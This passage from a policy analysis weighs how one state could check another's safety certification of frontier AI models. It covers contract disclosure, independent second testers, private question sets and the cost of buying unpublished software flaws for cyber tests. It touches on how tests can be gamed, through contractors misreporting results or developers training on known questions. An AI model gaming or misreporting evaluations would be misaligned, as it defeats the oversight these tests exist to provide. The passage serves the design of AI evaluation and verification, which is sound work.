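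Disclosing the contract helps the other state decide which row of the table applies, though it doesn't improve the test. If the contract shows no conflict, the other state no longer has to assume an even chance of one, and the figure falls from 6.2% to 2.6%. If it shows a serious conflict, the figure rises to 9.5%. The certifying state might refuse disclosure on commercial grounds, as DSIT did when it blacked out parts of its contracts. It could also leave out side agreements, since another government can't search the contractor's files. A treaty could address the commercial objection by letting a small group of foreign officials read the contracts confidentially.

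A second tester from another country would help more, because its errors are more likely to differ from the first tester's. The closest precedent is the international network of government AI institutes, which has ten members and published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined who did what in each exercise.

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran independent tests in the two later exercises, and France, Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations in the last one. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. Canada has no documented role in running models either. A state in Kenya's position would have its name on the report without having checked any of the results itself. The automated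 scoring was also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and this problem would affect every participant that used those tools.

For certification, the second tester would therefore need to run the model itself, with its own questions and scoring. It would also have to report directly to its own government, so that the certifying state could not hide a failure. This arrangement gives the 1.1% figure when the first contractor is conflicted. The two testers would ideally not share major funders, since a recent study found that evaluation funding is concentrated among a few sources.

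Testing by foreign governments faces serious obstacles. China, the country the United States would most need to convince with its certificates, is not a member of the network, and the United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise. A useful test also requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and giving that version to a foreign government's tester would provide the help that the ban is meant to prevent. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends shared definitions of access levels so that developers and evaluators in different places can agree on what a tester may see. Foreign testers could work on the developer's premises, with officials present, and take away only scores. But by watching them, the host would learn which weapons routes worried them.

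A second tester would also make honest developers more likely to fail a test by mistake. If each test wrongly flags 5% of compliant models, about 10% would fail at least one of the two. States would need a way to settle disagreements, such as a third test, before anyone accused a government of breaking the treaty.

Repeat tests on private questions are a compromise. The other state writes the questions and sends them to the certifying state, whose contractor or officials run them on the model. The developer can't have trained on questions it has never seen, and the first contractor can't have leaked them. No foreigner needs direct access to the model. But the other state would have to score the answers itself, or at least see the transcripts, because otherwise the same contractor could misreport the results. It would also have to trust that the model tested was the one on the market.

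Private questions are expensive, especially those about cyberattacks. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company Equistamp, told Axios that a responsible test of whether models can exploit serious unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and governments such as Russia's and North Korea's push prices up. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, more than the US government's only known order to SecureBio. Each flaw is also hard to reuse, because the first test exposes it to the developer's computers. Biological questions should be cheaper because much of the work doesn't need classified material, but asking them would still reveal something about what a state fears.

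Equistamp is also a subcontractor in the European Commission's weapons-risk consortium. Canal said that a frontier AI company had dismissed his concern about the cost and suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. He did not name the company, and Axios did not report whether it was a client. If the Commission's consortium ever wrote the private questions for checking a foreign certificate, the foreign government would have good reason to ask whether the company was an Equistamp client.
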